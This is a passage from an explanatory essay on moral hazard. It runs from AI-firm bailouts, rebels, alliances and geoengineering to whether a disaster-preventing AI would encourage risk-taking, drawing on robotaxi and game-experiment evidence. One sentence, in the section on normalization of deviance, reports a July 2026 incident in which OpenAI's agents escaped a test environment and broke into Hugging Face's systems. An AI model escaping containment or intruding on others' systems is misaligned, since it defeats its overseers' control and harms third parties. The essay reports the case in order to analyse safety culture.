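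None of these statements is evidence that AI companies have taken greater risks because they expect help. The S&P 500 index of large American companies rose by 4.7% on the day Huang returned, but investors may have valued his leadership, or relief from the uncertainty, more than any hint of future bailouts. The companies expect AI to be very profitable, so they might be spending just as much even if they were certain nobody would save them. It would be better evidence if lenders charged AI companies less interest than their risk of default warranted, or if firms that the government seemed likely to save borrowed more than similar firms without that prospect.

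The sector's finances offer mixed evidence about how tempting a gamble would be. A 2026 analysis from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, found that the debts of the five largest cloud-computing companies were still manageable. Their owners therefore have a lot to lose, like the owners of the bank that owed only 75.

Van Nieuwerburgh writes for Columbia Business School, however, that much of the money for data centres comes from outside investors and private lenders, which spreads the risk through the financial system. An insurer or pension fund may regard its technology shares, data-centre property and private loans as separate investments, although all of them depend on future demand for AI. A stress test in the Chicago analysis suggested that the situation was not a repeat of 2008. But shared exposure of this kind makes a government reluctant to let firms fail,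 even if nobody took it on to get a bailout.

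## Outside protection and the risks taken by states

States and armed groups also take risks because they expect someone stronger to come to their aid. Unlike climbers or banks, they have enemies, who take the expected help into account too. The leaders who choose the risks may suffer little of the resulting harm.

### Rebels who expect a rescue

After the Cold War, Western governments increasingly accepted that outsiders should stop a state from massacring its own people. In 2005 the United Nations endorsed this idea as the "responsibility to protect". In 2008 the political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* that the prospect of such intervention causes some of the massacres it is meant to prevent.

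Kuperman observes that most mass killing by states is retaliation for a rebellion. In one count he cites, the victims' group had challenged the state in at least 30 of 44 episodes between 1943 and 1988. Most disadvantaged groups do not rebel. In 1995, only 22 of 268 were fighting a serious guerrilla war. But if a group's leaders expect outsiders to step in, rebellion looks less dangerous and more likely to succeed, so some take up arms. Others attack officials to provoke a massacre that will bring outsiders in, which Kuperman likens to insurance fraud. Help then usually arrives too late, or is too weak, to protect the civilians.

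Suppose rebel leaders value victory at 100 and count the likely retaliation against their people as a loss of 20. They have a 5% chance of winning alone and a 60% chance with outside help. Fighting alone gains them 5 on average, which is less than the loss of 20, so they stay peaceful if they expect no help. They rebel once they put the chance of help above about 27%. If they count only half of their people's suffering, perhaps because they will be safe in the hills when soldiers reach the villages, a chance of just over 9% is enough.

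Kuperman offers several reasons why a government may retaliate even though the prospect of intervention should deter it. Each side may believe what it wants to about the outsiders' plans. The government may want to frighten other restless groups, or hope to crush the revolt before anyone can intervene. Its leaders may also have personal reasons to keep fighting when compromise would be better for the country.

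### Bosnia and Kosovo

Kuperman tested his argument on two wars in the former Yugoslavia, interviewing at least a dozen leaders of the group that rebelled in each. He concluded that they had counted on outside help when they rebelled. He rejected the explanations that they had failed to foresee retaliation, had expected an attack anyway, or had thought they could win alone.

In the summer of 1991 Alija Izetbegović, the Muslim president of the Yugoslav republic of Bosnia, agreed to keep it in Yugoslavia. In early 1992 the Muslim leaders twice agreed to divide Bosnia into ethnic cantons before independence. They backed out each time and declared independence in March 1992. Serb forces soon took about 70% of the territory, and the war killed roughly 100,000 people, most of them Muslims. The peace agreement of 1995 divided the country much as the cantons would have.

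Most of the leaders told Kuperman they had known the Serbs would attack and that their own forces could not stop them. They had expected several thousand deaths, as in Croatia's war the year before, followed by a rescue. Omer Behmen, an influential figure in the ruling party, said his side had to hold out until other countries stepped in. American officials had encouraged Izetbegović to abandon the cantons, and the United States had promised to recognise the new state. The Americans hoped this would deter the Serbs, but the Muslim leaders took it as a promise of protection.

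In Kosovo, a province of Serbia, the Albanian majority suffered much worse discrimination than Bosnia's Muslims had, yet avoided violence for most of the 1990s. The Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) began a full-scale rebellion in 1998. Dugi Gorani, who later negotiated for the Albanians, said everyone had realised that "the more civilians die, intervention comes nearer". In October 1998 the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, accepted a ceasefire and withdrew troops under threat of NATO bombing, and the KLA used the pause to retake ground. Serbia resumed its campaign, and NATO started bombing in March 1999. Serb forces then expelled about 850,000 Albanians and killed about 10,000. Milošević gave in after eleven weeks of bombing, and the refugees returned.

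Western officials had said repeatedly that NATO would not become the KLA's air force. The rebels correctly expected that pictures of suffering civilians would change the officials' minds. As on Denali, the threat to withhold help failed because nobody believed the rescuer could bear to carry it out.

Former leaders may misremember or embellish their motives, so Kuperman checked their accounts against reports from the time. The plan to draw foreign forces into Kosovo appeared in a 1993 press report, nearly five years before the rebels acted on it, so the leaders did not invent it afterwards.

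It is harder to tell what would have happened if nobody had expected help. Most of the Bosnian leaders said they would still have seceded, but later and with more weapons. A founder of the KLA said that without foreign support the group would have planned for a war of 10 to 15 years. The hope of rescue influenced when and how these groups fought, but they might have fought without it. The forces that committed the massacres are responsible for them, whatever the rebels expected.

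### How much rebels count on help

Bellamy and Williams (2012), in *On the limits of moral hazard*, objected that intervention is too rare, and rebels rely on it too little, for Kuperman's argument to explain much. Kuperman counted 20 states where outsiders had sent troops to protect civilians since 1990. But his definition of intervention also included sanctions and even public condemnation, which are more common than troops and help a rebel army much less.

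Kuperman's argument could hold even though intervention is rare. In the example, leaders will rebel for a 10% chance of help if they discount their people's suffering, but not if they count it in full. His argument depends on how likely the rebels thought help was, and he documented this in detail for only two wars, both in the same part of Europe. He also chose wars in which a group did rebel. To learn how often hope of rescue leads to rebellion, researchers would also need to study groups that expected help and stayed peaceful.

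Some groups have reason to rebel even if they expect no help. In *Some Caution, Please*, Bílková warns against borrowing the idea of moral hazard from insurance too hastily, and adds the probability of genocidal violence to the analysis. If the government in the example is 80% likely to attack even if the group does not rebel, rebellion adds only 4 to the expected loss, which is less than the 5 the leaders expect to gain by fighting alone.

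The prospect of intervention can also make one side more willing to settle and the other less willing. In Darfur, according to African Arguments' *R2P in Theory and Politics (3)* (2009), fear of intervention pressed Sudan's government to sign a deal it disliked, while hope of intervention encouraged the rebels to hold out for more. If outsiders are likely to side with the government, potential rebels have a reason not to fight. Cunningham (2016), in *Preventing Civil War*, argues that the potential for overwhelming intervention can prevent civil wars because it leaves one side with almost no chance of winning.

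### When the prospect of intervention reduces atrocities

Kydd and Straus (2013), in *The Road to Hell*, modelled a government and a rebel group that try to reach a bargain. If they fail, the government decides how many atrocities to commit, and an outsider then decides whether to intervene. Kydd and Straus accepted that intervention can encourage rebellion by strengthening weak groups and reducing the losses from war. But they concluded that a stronger commitment to intervene would reduce atrocities overall if the outsider was fairly neutral and decision makers faced other penalties.

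The example of the rebel leaders shows why an outsider's neutrality matters. If an outsider is certain to come and will halve the harm from retaliation, but will not help the rebels win, the leaders expect to gain 5 from rebelling and lose 10, so they stay peaceful. If the outsider took their side, their expected gain would be 60. But neutrality may not be enough to prevent rebellion. If a neutral outsider prevented all the retaliation, the leaders would rebel because they would have a 5% chance of victory without suffering any harm from retaliation.

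Kydd (2017), in *Subsidizing Rebels, Taxing Atrocities*, used a related model to assess American options in the Syrian civil war. If outsiders arm the rebels regardless of how the government behaves, the government has no reason to spare civilians and may kill more of them to offset the rebels' added strength. Air strikes in response to atrocities give it a reason to stop, but they may also prolong the war, because rebels are more willing to keep fighting when their civilians are safer. Kydd therefore thought strikes were more likely to do good when the rebels cared little about civilian deaths, since such rebels would have kept fighting anyway.

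These conclusions come from models rather than records of wars, but they are compatible with Kuperman's cases. In Kosovo, NATO eventually fought on the rebels' side, and Kydd and Straus would expect that kind of intervention to encourage rebellion.

### Allies who provoke their rivals

A military alliance is a promise of rescue. The protected state may recklessly pick quarrels it would have avoided on its own, which makes war more likely. It may also free ride, relying on its ally's forces and spending less on its own, which leaves the ally with a larger bill even if war never comes. An opinion piece for CSIS, a Washington think tank, blames open-ended American guarantees for both problems.

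A treaty can discourage recklessness by promising help only if the other side attacks first. In *Constructing International Security*, Benson counted 259 alliances between 1816 and 2000 that aimed to deter attacks. Of these, 139 had such a condition, 74 promised help whatever happened, and 46 did not clearly oblige the allies to fight. A conditional promise does nothing about free riding, because a state that trusts its ally to repel an attack can still neglect its own army.

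The United States left part of its promise vague in its 1954 treaty with the Chinese Nationalists, who governed Taiwan. It agreed to defend Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, but other territories only "as may be determined by mutual agreement". The Nationalists also held small islands just off the Chinese mainland, where skirmishes were frequent. American officials feared that if they firmly promised to defend those islands, the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, would use the promise to pull the United States into a war with Communist China. Benson points out that a promise that depended on who attacked first would have been difficult to apply, because it would have been hard to tell who had started a fight there.

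Ambiguity about whether the protector will intervene has to restrain the ally without inviting the rival to attack. Suppose the rival holds back if it thinks the chance of American intervention is above 40%, and the ally starts trouble if it thinks the chance is above 60%. A 50% chance then restrains both. But if deterring the rival takes a 70% chance, no single probability will restrain both, and the protector needs a promise that treats an attack on its ally differently from an attack by its ally.

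In *Ally provocateur*, Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013) looked for recklessness in records of disputes from 1816 to 2000. They studied pairs of states that were close neighbours or included a major power. For each year, they recorded whether one state had started a dispute by threatening, displaying or using force against the other. They called a state revisionist if it had publicly demanded a change in matters such as territory or policy. The table shows how often states started a dispute with and without an unconditional promise of help against the other state.

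| | Unconditional promise | No unconditional promise |
|---|---|---|
| Revisionist states | 109 of 159 (69%) | 1,505 of 3,067 (49%) |
| Other states | 21 of 10,294 (0.2%) | 564 of 174,806 (0.3%) |

The estimates, adjusted for other influences, imply that an unconditional promise raised a revisionist state's odds of starting a dispute by almost 90%, and a conditional promise by about 14%. States content with the status quo did not become aggressive when they had an unconditional promise.

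This supports the idea that treaty terms matter, but protectors do not make promises at random. They may give unconditional promises to the allies in the most danger, which would have had more disputes anyway. States also tend to voice demands when a dispute is already close. The 159 cases are yearly observations, so a few long rivalries could account for many of them.

### How rivals and protectors respond

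A bolder ally can make war less likely if its boldness deters the rival. *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* (Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) models a challenger that decides whether to threaten a state, which then gives in or fights.

Suppose the state has 100 and the challenger is considering threatening war unless it gets 50. In a war, the state would lose territory worth 30 on average and suffer 30 in damage, leaving it with 40. It would rather give in and keep 50, so the challenger makes the threat. Now suppose an ally promises aid worth 20 in a war. Fighting would leave the state with 60, so it would resist. The challenger would gain 30 from the war on average but spend 40 fighting, so it makes no threat, and the ally never has to send the aid.

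The promise of protection makes the state more willing to fight, which is the usual complaint about moral hazard, but in this model it prevents the war. The model shows why it can be useful for the protected state to resist threats more firmly. It doesn't show what happens when that state starts the quarrel, because the challenger always makes the first move.

The protector can also refuse to follow a reckless ally. Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, examined every American military conflict since 1948, a period in which the United States had more than 60 formal allies. He found only five in which an alliance might have dragged the United States in: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in these cases, he thought other motives were important or the United States had limited its support. He also found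 at least four cases in which allies held the United States back, and seven in which it restrained an ally or broke a commitment.

The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances* quotes the political scientist Dan Drezner calling Vietnam "a pretty big exception". Beckley's count of conflicts gives a long war the same weight as a brief crisis. It also does not measure how many risks the allies took, because an ally can provoke a rival without persuading Americans to fight. Beckley credits American leaders with writing loopholes into their treaties. If these loopholes kept the country out of wars, the low count shows that the precautions worked, but it is weaker evidence of how dangerous an unconditional promise would have been.

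### Allies who arm too little

Benson and colleagues contrast their approach with an older one that treats an alliance's security as a public good, benefiting every member no matter who pays. They trace the older approach to Olson and Zeckhauser (1966).

Suppose a large state would spend 100 on defence if it were alone and a small state would spend 10. If they become allies against the same enemy, the large state's 100 already gives the small state more protection than it would have bought for itself, so the small state spends nothing and the large state pays for everything. Each unit of spending protects both states, so if doubling the total always halves the value of the next unit, they would do best to spend 110 between them, slightly more than they do.

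The small state in this example does not provoke anyone. Its protector objects to the expense, just as taxpayers may resent paying for a climber's rescue even when it is cheap enough to be worthwhile. Low spending does not prove that a state is free riding, because a country with no dangerous neighbours would spend little even without an ally. The CSIS piece gives limited threats as another reason why European members of NATO have spent less than the US government wanted.

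### Cooling the planet instead of cutting emissions

Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions are also a public good, and solar geoengineering could serve as a rescue for countries that fail to make them. Suppose each of ten countries faces climate damage of 20. Cutting its emissions costs a country 5 and reduces the damage in every country by 2. No country gains by cutting alone, but under a treaty in which all ten cut, each would spend 5 and avoid damage of 20.

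If geoengineering could prevent 80% of the damage almost for free, the treaty would save each country only 4, less than its cost of 5, and governments would have no reason to keep it. They would be right to drop it if the cooling were certain to last.

But reflecting sunlight leaves the carbon dioxide in the air, so the planet would warm quickly if the cooling stopped. If there is a 10% chance of this and the sudden warming would cause damage of 40, the average damage without emission cuts is 7.6, and the treaty is worth keeping. Leaders who expect to leave office before the cooling stops may ignore that risk and drop the treaty anyway. As with a levee, the protection can work well for years while the harm from a failure grows.

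Other countries may respond differently. A government that feared the effect of a neighbour's geoengineering on its own rainfall might push harder for emission cuts, to make the cooling unnecessary. Nobody has yet cooled the planet this way, so researchers have relied largely on surveys and laboratory games. These can show whether hearing about geoengineering makes people less willing to support or pay for emission cuts, but not whether a government would abandon a treaty, because the players risk a few dollars of their own, while a government's choice mostly affects other people, many of them not yet born.

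## Whether an AI known to prevent disasters would lead to greater risks

Suppose a future AI could stop most epidemics, industrial accidents and wars before they did much harm, and everyone knew it. The argument that it would make the world more dangerous has four premises:

1. The AI would intervene, and people would expect it to.
2. Its help would lower the private cost of taking a risk, meaning the cost to whoever takes it.
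3. People, firms and states would respond by taking more risks.
4. The added risks would do more harm than the AI prevented.

If only the first three are true, people behave more dangerously but may still be safer overall, as drivers with seat belts are. Nobody has built such an AI, so the evidence comes from cautious machines that people already use or encounter, and from games and models that simulate parts of the problem.

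### Who would count on a rescue

The first premise is most plausible for everyday dangers and least plausible for states in a crisis, because people learn what to expect from a rescuer by watching it. A pedestrian in Phoenix can see driverless cars stop for people several times a day. A general who wonders whether an AI would halt a nuclear war has no earlier cases to go by, and may suspect that a rival government controls the AI. A chemical company falls in between. It might have seen the AI prevent leaks at other plants, but it couldn't be sure of the same help after a leak caused by its own neglect.

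An AI could also prevent disasters without anyone noticing, for example by correcting a faulty instruction before a valve opened. People would not be counting on a rescue, but they would still see that accidents had become rare and might conclude that the work itself was safe. Suppose a plant's procedure has a 10% chance of causing an accident per use, and a hidden AI prevents nine in ten of those accidents. The chance of 50 uses in a row without an accident rises from 0.5% to about 61%. Managers who saw 50 uses without an accident would have good grounds for relaxing their precautions, even if they had never heard of the AI.

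Engineers drew a similar conclusion before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts. They had documented damage to the seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation gradually comes to accept a breach of its safety standards because nothing has gone wrong yet. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are making the same mistake when they treat a release that caused no catastrophe as evidence that the next one will be safe.

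Their evidence consists of case studies of Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. As they acknowledge, such cases can show how the process works but not how often it ends in disaster. They also mention a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If a hidden rescuer had stopped those agents at the last step, OpenAI might not have learned about the weakness in its tests. Keeping the rescuer secret would prevent people from relying on it, but it could lead them to underestimate the danger.

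### What the risk-taker still stands to lose

The second premise fails if the AI saves other people but not what the risk-taker has staked. Suppose a company can spend 2 a year on a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of an explosion from 5% to 1%. An explosion would destroy company property worth 100 and cause harm worth 400 to its neighbours, which the company would have to pay for.

| What the AI saves | Company's loss in an explosion | Yearly value of the precaution | Worth spending 2? |
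|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 20 | Yes |
| The neighbours | 100 | 4 | Yes |
| The neighbours and nine-tenths of the plant | 10 | 0.4 | No |

The company keeps taking this precaution until the AI also protects the company's property. It would drop a precaution that cost 5 as soon as the AI protected the neighbours, so an AI that only saves lives can still weaken some safeguards. But a company too poor to compensate its neighbours could only ever lose its own 100. If the AI protected the neighbours and let the plant burn, that company would have as much reason to be careful as before, and the neighbours would be safer.

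For individuals, the second premise is weakest when rescue comes too late to prevent pain or lasting injury. The climber in the earlier example takes care unless a rescuer will remove more than 37.5 of a loss of 100. An AI that kept her alive but could not save her frostbitten fingers might not remove that much.

Whether such an AI leads states to take greater risks depends largely on when it steps in. Suppose a disputed island is worth 10 to a government, but seizing it would carry a 5% chance of a nuclear war in which the government would lose 1,000. The expected loss of 50 exceeds the gain, so the government does not invade. If an AI would prevent nine in ten such wars but do nothing about the island, the expected loss falls to 5 and the government invades, raising the chance of nuclear war from zero to 0.5%. If the AI would instead stop the invasion itself, the government has nothing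 to gain by trying, so stepping in early can remove the reward for taking a risk as well as the harm.

### How people treat a cooperative machine

People may hesitate to exploit a human rescuer because they would feel guilty. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments testing whether people show the same restraint towards machines. Participants played economic games for small sums with either an anonymous person or an AI.

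In the Trust game, the first player can end the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or let the second player choose between giving each of them 70 and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. The AI's choices imitated those of human players. Most second players expected their partner to trust them, whether it was an AI (83%) or a person (79%), but they were much less willing to choose the equal split when their partner was an AI.

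| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |

The small difference in the last row could be due to chance. In Stag Hunt, a player who betrays a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than they would have earned by cooperating. If people had mainly wanted to beat the machine, they would have betrayed it here too. Instead, they seem to have exploited the AI when they could gain from it. They reported guilt about exploiting people but not machines.

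These results show that people will take advantage of a cooperative AI, which is different from putting themselves in danger because an AI will save them. A second player who betrayed the AI gained 60 cents and risked nothing. Nobody suffered when the AI lost its points, so betraying it may have been reasonable. The finding matters most where people are careful partly out of concern for the rescuer. For example, a climber who prepares well to avoid endangering a helicopter crew would lose that reason if the helicopter flew itself.

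The effect also varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 of the earlier American participants, using the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. The Japanese players cooperated with the AI as much as with people, and felt much the same about exploiting either. The researchers had predicted that they would exploit the AI too, though perhaps less. They mention Buddhist and animist traditions as a possible reason for the result, but surveys of Japanese attitudes to robots are mixed. Forecasts based on American players may be wrong for other countries.

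### Drivers and pedestrians around robotaxis

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are a more realistic test of how people respond to cautious machines. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes an early prediction by Adam Millard-Ball, who studies urban planning. Crossing a road is a game of chicken between pedestrian and driver, and a pedestrian who knows the car will always stop can always win. He thought pedestrians might bring traffic in city centres almost to a halt. Cities might respond with fences and fines, or travellers might go back to driving themselves because human drivers would get through faster.

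There are anecdotes of such behaviour. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* quotes a driver who goes ahead of Waymo robotaxis even when it is not her turn. "I know that automatic car is gonna stop," she explained. The newsletter Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* claims that pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in Phoenix are beginning to learn that robotaxis will not insist on their right of way. Neither article gives figures on how common this is.

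Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used Waymo's recordings of real traffic to compare how closely human drivers cut in front of Waymos and in front of other human drivers. The median gap was 7.58 metres across 706 cut-ins ahead of a Waymo, and 9.57 metres across 3,172 cut-ins ahead of a human driver nearby. The difference was similar when they compared only cases in which the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h.

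Drivers may have left less room because they knew the Waymo would give way. Or they may have judged, correctly, that a car that brakes reliably needs less room, in which case the smaller gap need not make a crash more likely. The closest cut-ins give some support to the second explanation. Drivers left less than five metres in 9% of cut-ins in front of a Waymo, compared with 14% in front of a human driver. The typical driver was also going about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo behind, so the gap was growing.

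The size of the difference is somewhat uncertain. Alhuraish and colleagues report a median shortest distance of 12.1 metres during the manoeuvre, which is longer than the median gap at the moment of entry. That should be impossible if they measured both in the same way.

Smaller studies have had mixed results. In Britain, researchers at the Transport Research Laboratory found that most drivers did not change their behaviour around automated vehicles, according to Road Safety GB's *Majority of human drivers don’t ‘bully’ autonomous vehicles* (2017). They thought drivers did not yet know enough about the vehicles to take advantage of them. In a driving simulator study, *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations* (2019), people were more willing to merge in front of an automated vehicle when they were short of time. *Behavioral adaptations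 of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (2022), a Dutch field test with 18 drivers, found that the drivers merged closer in front of a car they could recognise as automated. In another simulator study, *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, more than 90% of participants changed their driving, but in different ways, so the overall effect was unclear.

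*Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a survey by Zhao and colleagues of 493 people in Australia, who said they would be more willing to make a risky crossing in front of an automated vehicle than in front of a human driver. Their actual behaviour may differ from their survey answers.

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) watched 27 people each walk 20 times across the path of a small self-driving vehicle. The software sometimes slowed the vehicle for them and sometimes did not. A person on board could cut the power in an emergency, and had to three times. Each time, the pedestrian said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator, and would have been less aggressive without the emergency stop.

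This is unusually direct evidence of people taking a risk because they expected a rescue, although the rescuer was human. The evidence consists of only three stops in 540 crossings, and the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, which is unlikely to frighten anyone. The same people might have been much less willing to test the operator's attention at the speed of real traffic.

Waymo has since made its cars drive more assertively. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that they had begun changing lanes abruptly and pulling away as soon as a pedestrian had passed. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, said the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because passive ones disrupt traffic, particularly in San Francisco. He did not say that people had been exploiting the cars, so the change does not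 prove that they had.

Any liberties people took with the earlier, more cautious cars did not cancel the safety benefit. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026) presented a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars were in 64 crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there was little data, the cars crashed slightly more often than people.

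These counts already include any crashes caused by other people taking advantage of the cars. At the human rate there would have been about 200 crashes. If the cars would have had only 40 had everyone around them behaved as usual, then other people's risk-taking offset 24 of the 160 crashes the cars could have avoided, or 15%. The 40 is invented, because nobody has measured how the cars would do among people who treated them like any other vehicle. The study also leaves out harm elsewhere, since a pedestrian who gets used to stepping in front of Waymos might step in front of a human driver who is looking at a phone.

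### Whether helpful machines set an example

A machine that helps everybody might instead encourage people to behave better. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) models a population of people and AI agents who play one round of the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In one version, a player can give up 1 point to give the other player 2. A "Samaritan" AI always does this, while a "Discriminatory" AI does it only if the other player is cooperative, which it can tell without error.

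From time to time, a person compares her payoff with another player's and may copy what that player does. The probability that she does so is

1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))),

where f_A is her payoff, f_B is the other player's, and β measures how much payoffs influence her. If β is zero, she might as well toss a coin. If β is large, she almost always copies players who are doing better and ignores those who are doing worse.

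Samaritan machines help selfish people as readily as generous ones, so they give nobody a material incentive to cooperate. But they always cooperate, which gives people more cooperators to copy. Discriminatory machines reward cooperation, but they give selfish people no example to copy because selfish people only see them refuse to help. Booker and colleagues' equations imply that everyone in a very large population ends up cooperating once the proportion of machines exceeds the shares shown here.

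| Influence of payoffs (β) | Chance that a selfish person copies a Samaritan machine | Samaritan machines needed | Discriminatory machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 99% | 50% |

Samaritan machines therefore do better than Discriminatory ones where people give little attention to payoffs, and worse where people give them close attention. Booker and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated smaller populations.

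This model is a counterexample to the idea that unconditional help must make people behave worse, but it fits a rescuer poorly. In the model, people and machines face the same choice, so people can copy what the machine does. An AI that stops an epidemic doesn't show laboratory workers how to handle a virus safely. The model also assumes that people will copy a machine. American players in the 2021 experiments saw the AI cooperate and mostly took the money, although they played only one round, so they had little chance to learn from its example.

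### Safer technology in a race

Firms and states racing to build a powerful technology might use a safety improvement to go faster rather than to have fewer accidents. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that can each deploy a new technology now or wait until they understand it better. A more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning the race, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. A disaster counts as a loss of 1 for each state, losing the race as a loss of *e*, and winning as no loss. The number *e*, between 0 and 1, measures the enmity between the states.

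In a simplified example of the mechanism, a state chooses once between a cautious design and a bold one, picking whichever has the smaller expected loss. The cautious design has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and wins half the time if there is no disaster. The bold design is more likely to cause a disaster, but wins 80% of the time if there is none.

| Enmity (*e*) | Bold design's chance of disaster | Expected loss, cautious | Expected loss, bold | State's choice | Actual chance of disaster |
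|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | 0.159 | 0.248 | Cautious | 1% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 0.159 | 0.154 | Bold | 10% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 0.307 | 0.296 | Bold | 20% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 0.307 | 0.208 | Bold | 10% |

Halving the danger of the bold design makes a disaster between mild rivals ten times as likely, because the state now finds the design worth using. When the rivalry is bitter, the state was already using the bold design, so the same improvement halves the chance of a disaster.

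The full model behaves similarly. With an enmity of 0.3 and one state ahead, both states can refrain from deploying their most powerful versions as long as each such deployment has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have, and the total risk jumps. Further safety improvements then reduce it. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces a related model, adds that this kind of compensation can happen without any competitor, but competition often makes it worse.

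Stafford and colleagues note that this is risk compensation rather than moral hazard, because the technology itself becomes less dangerous and nobody else bears the harm. An AI that prevented disasters would change the choice in the same way. Suppose that enmity is 0.3, the bold design has a 20% chance of disaster and the cautious design a 1% chance, and an AI averts nine in ten disasters from either design. The risks fall to 2% and 0.1%. The state then switches from the cautious design to the bold one, so the chance of disaster is 2%, twice what it was before the AI existed.

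The result depends on how much extra power a state or company gains by accepting more danger, and nobody has measured this for AI. If the bold design won only 55% of the time, the state with an enmity of 0.3 would stay cautious even if engineers halved the bold design's risk.

Developers may also be responding mainly to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants for a race of at least five rounds. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely, advance one and a half steps and receive a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe development raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

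Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum was 60% as when it was 90%. Their attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. They were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Being ahead tended to make players who had been playing safe more likely to keep doing so.

If AI developers behave like these players, a rescuer might change their conduct less than the third premise suggests, because they would already be taking risks for fear of falling behind. But the experiment had no rescuer, and a good rescuer would make the danger low, so the group with a 10% maximum is the more relevant comparison. Players in that group seem to have played somewhat less safely, although after the first round the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. The players were also risking only their own winnings,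 whereas most of the harm from a developer's mistake could fall on other people.

### If the AI failed everywhere at once

The fourth premise is weakest for the everyday risks that individuals take. The break-even rule for levees and safety equipment implies that if an AI averted 99% of disasters, people would have to take more than a hundred times as many risks for expected harm to exceed its old level. Roofers in harnesses, by comparison, took 55% more. There is no such margin for risks that nobody took before, such as the invasion of the island, because the expected harm from them was zero and any increase exceeds that.

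The rule also treats disasters as separate events. A levee protects one town, but a single AI might protect every town, and a software fault, a cyberattack or a decision by its owner could end that protection everywhere at once. Suppose each of 1,000 towns has a 1% chance of a disaster each year. An AI prevents all these disasters, but each year there is a 1% chance that it stops working for the whole year.

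| | Disasters in a normal year | Disasters in a year when the AI fails | Harm per disaster | Average harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | n/a | 1 | 10 |
| AI, same risks | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| AI, ten times the risks | 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| AI, ten times the risks, no outside help | 0 | 100 | 20 | 20 |

With ten times the risks, average harm is still only a tenth of what it was without the AI. But each town in trouble gets less help from the others when 100 of the 1,000 towns need doctors and food at once than when only ten do. The towns may also have closed their own emergency services years earlier. If each disaster then does 20 times as much harm, average harm is twice what it was without the AI.

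If the AI's yearly chance of failure is *f*, and a disaster during a failure does *m* times the usual harm, risks can grow by a factor of 1/(*f* × *m*) before average harm exceeds its old level. With *f* at 1% and *m* at 20, that factor is only five. A fivefold increase seems unlikely for roofers or drivers, but more plausible for a state or company that would switch from a cautious design to a bold one.

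Average harm may be the wrong measure. If disasters strike independently, a year with 100 of them would almost never happen without the AI. With the AI and ten times the risks, there is about a 40% chance that the AI fails in at least one year out of 50, and around 100 towns would be struck in such a year. A society that could recover from ten disasters every year, but not from 100 in a single year, would be safer without the AI even if average harm were lower with it.

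Nobody knows any of these quantities for a real AI. The chance of failure is especially hard to learn from experience. An AI with a 1% yearly chance of failure would probably go ten years without failing, but one with a 20% yearly chance would still have about an 11% chance of doing so. The chance of failure might also rise as people took more risks, if the AI could handle only a limited number of emergencies at once.

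The extra harm per disaster depends on how many seemingly unneeded skills and supplies people keep, so it could grow with each year that the AI prevents disasters. The robotaxi studies and the laboratory games measured changes in particular habits, so they do not show how much more danger people would accept overall. No one has measured how states behave under a rescuer that can stop wars.

It is equally unclear what people would gain from the added risks. The climber was right to skip precautions when rescue required few resources, and people who could rely on an AI to rescue them might attempt useful experiments and journeys that are too dangerous now. Those gains could justify some increase in expected harm, but the justification would be weaker if someone else had chosen the risk for the people in danger, as with the passengers on smugglers' boats.

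## How a rescuer can stop its help being exploited

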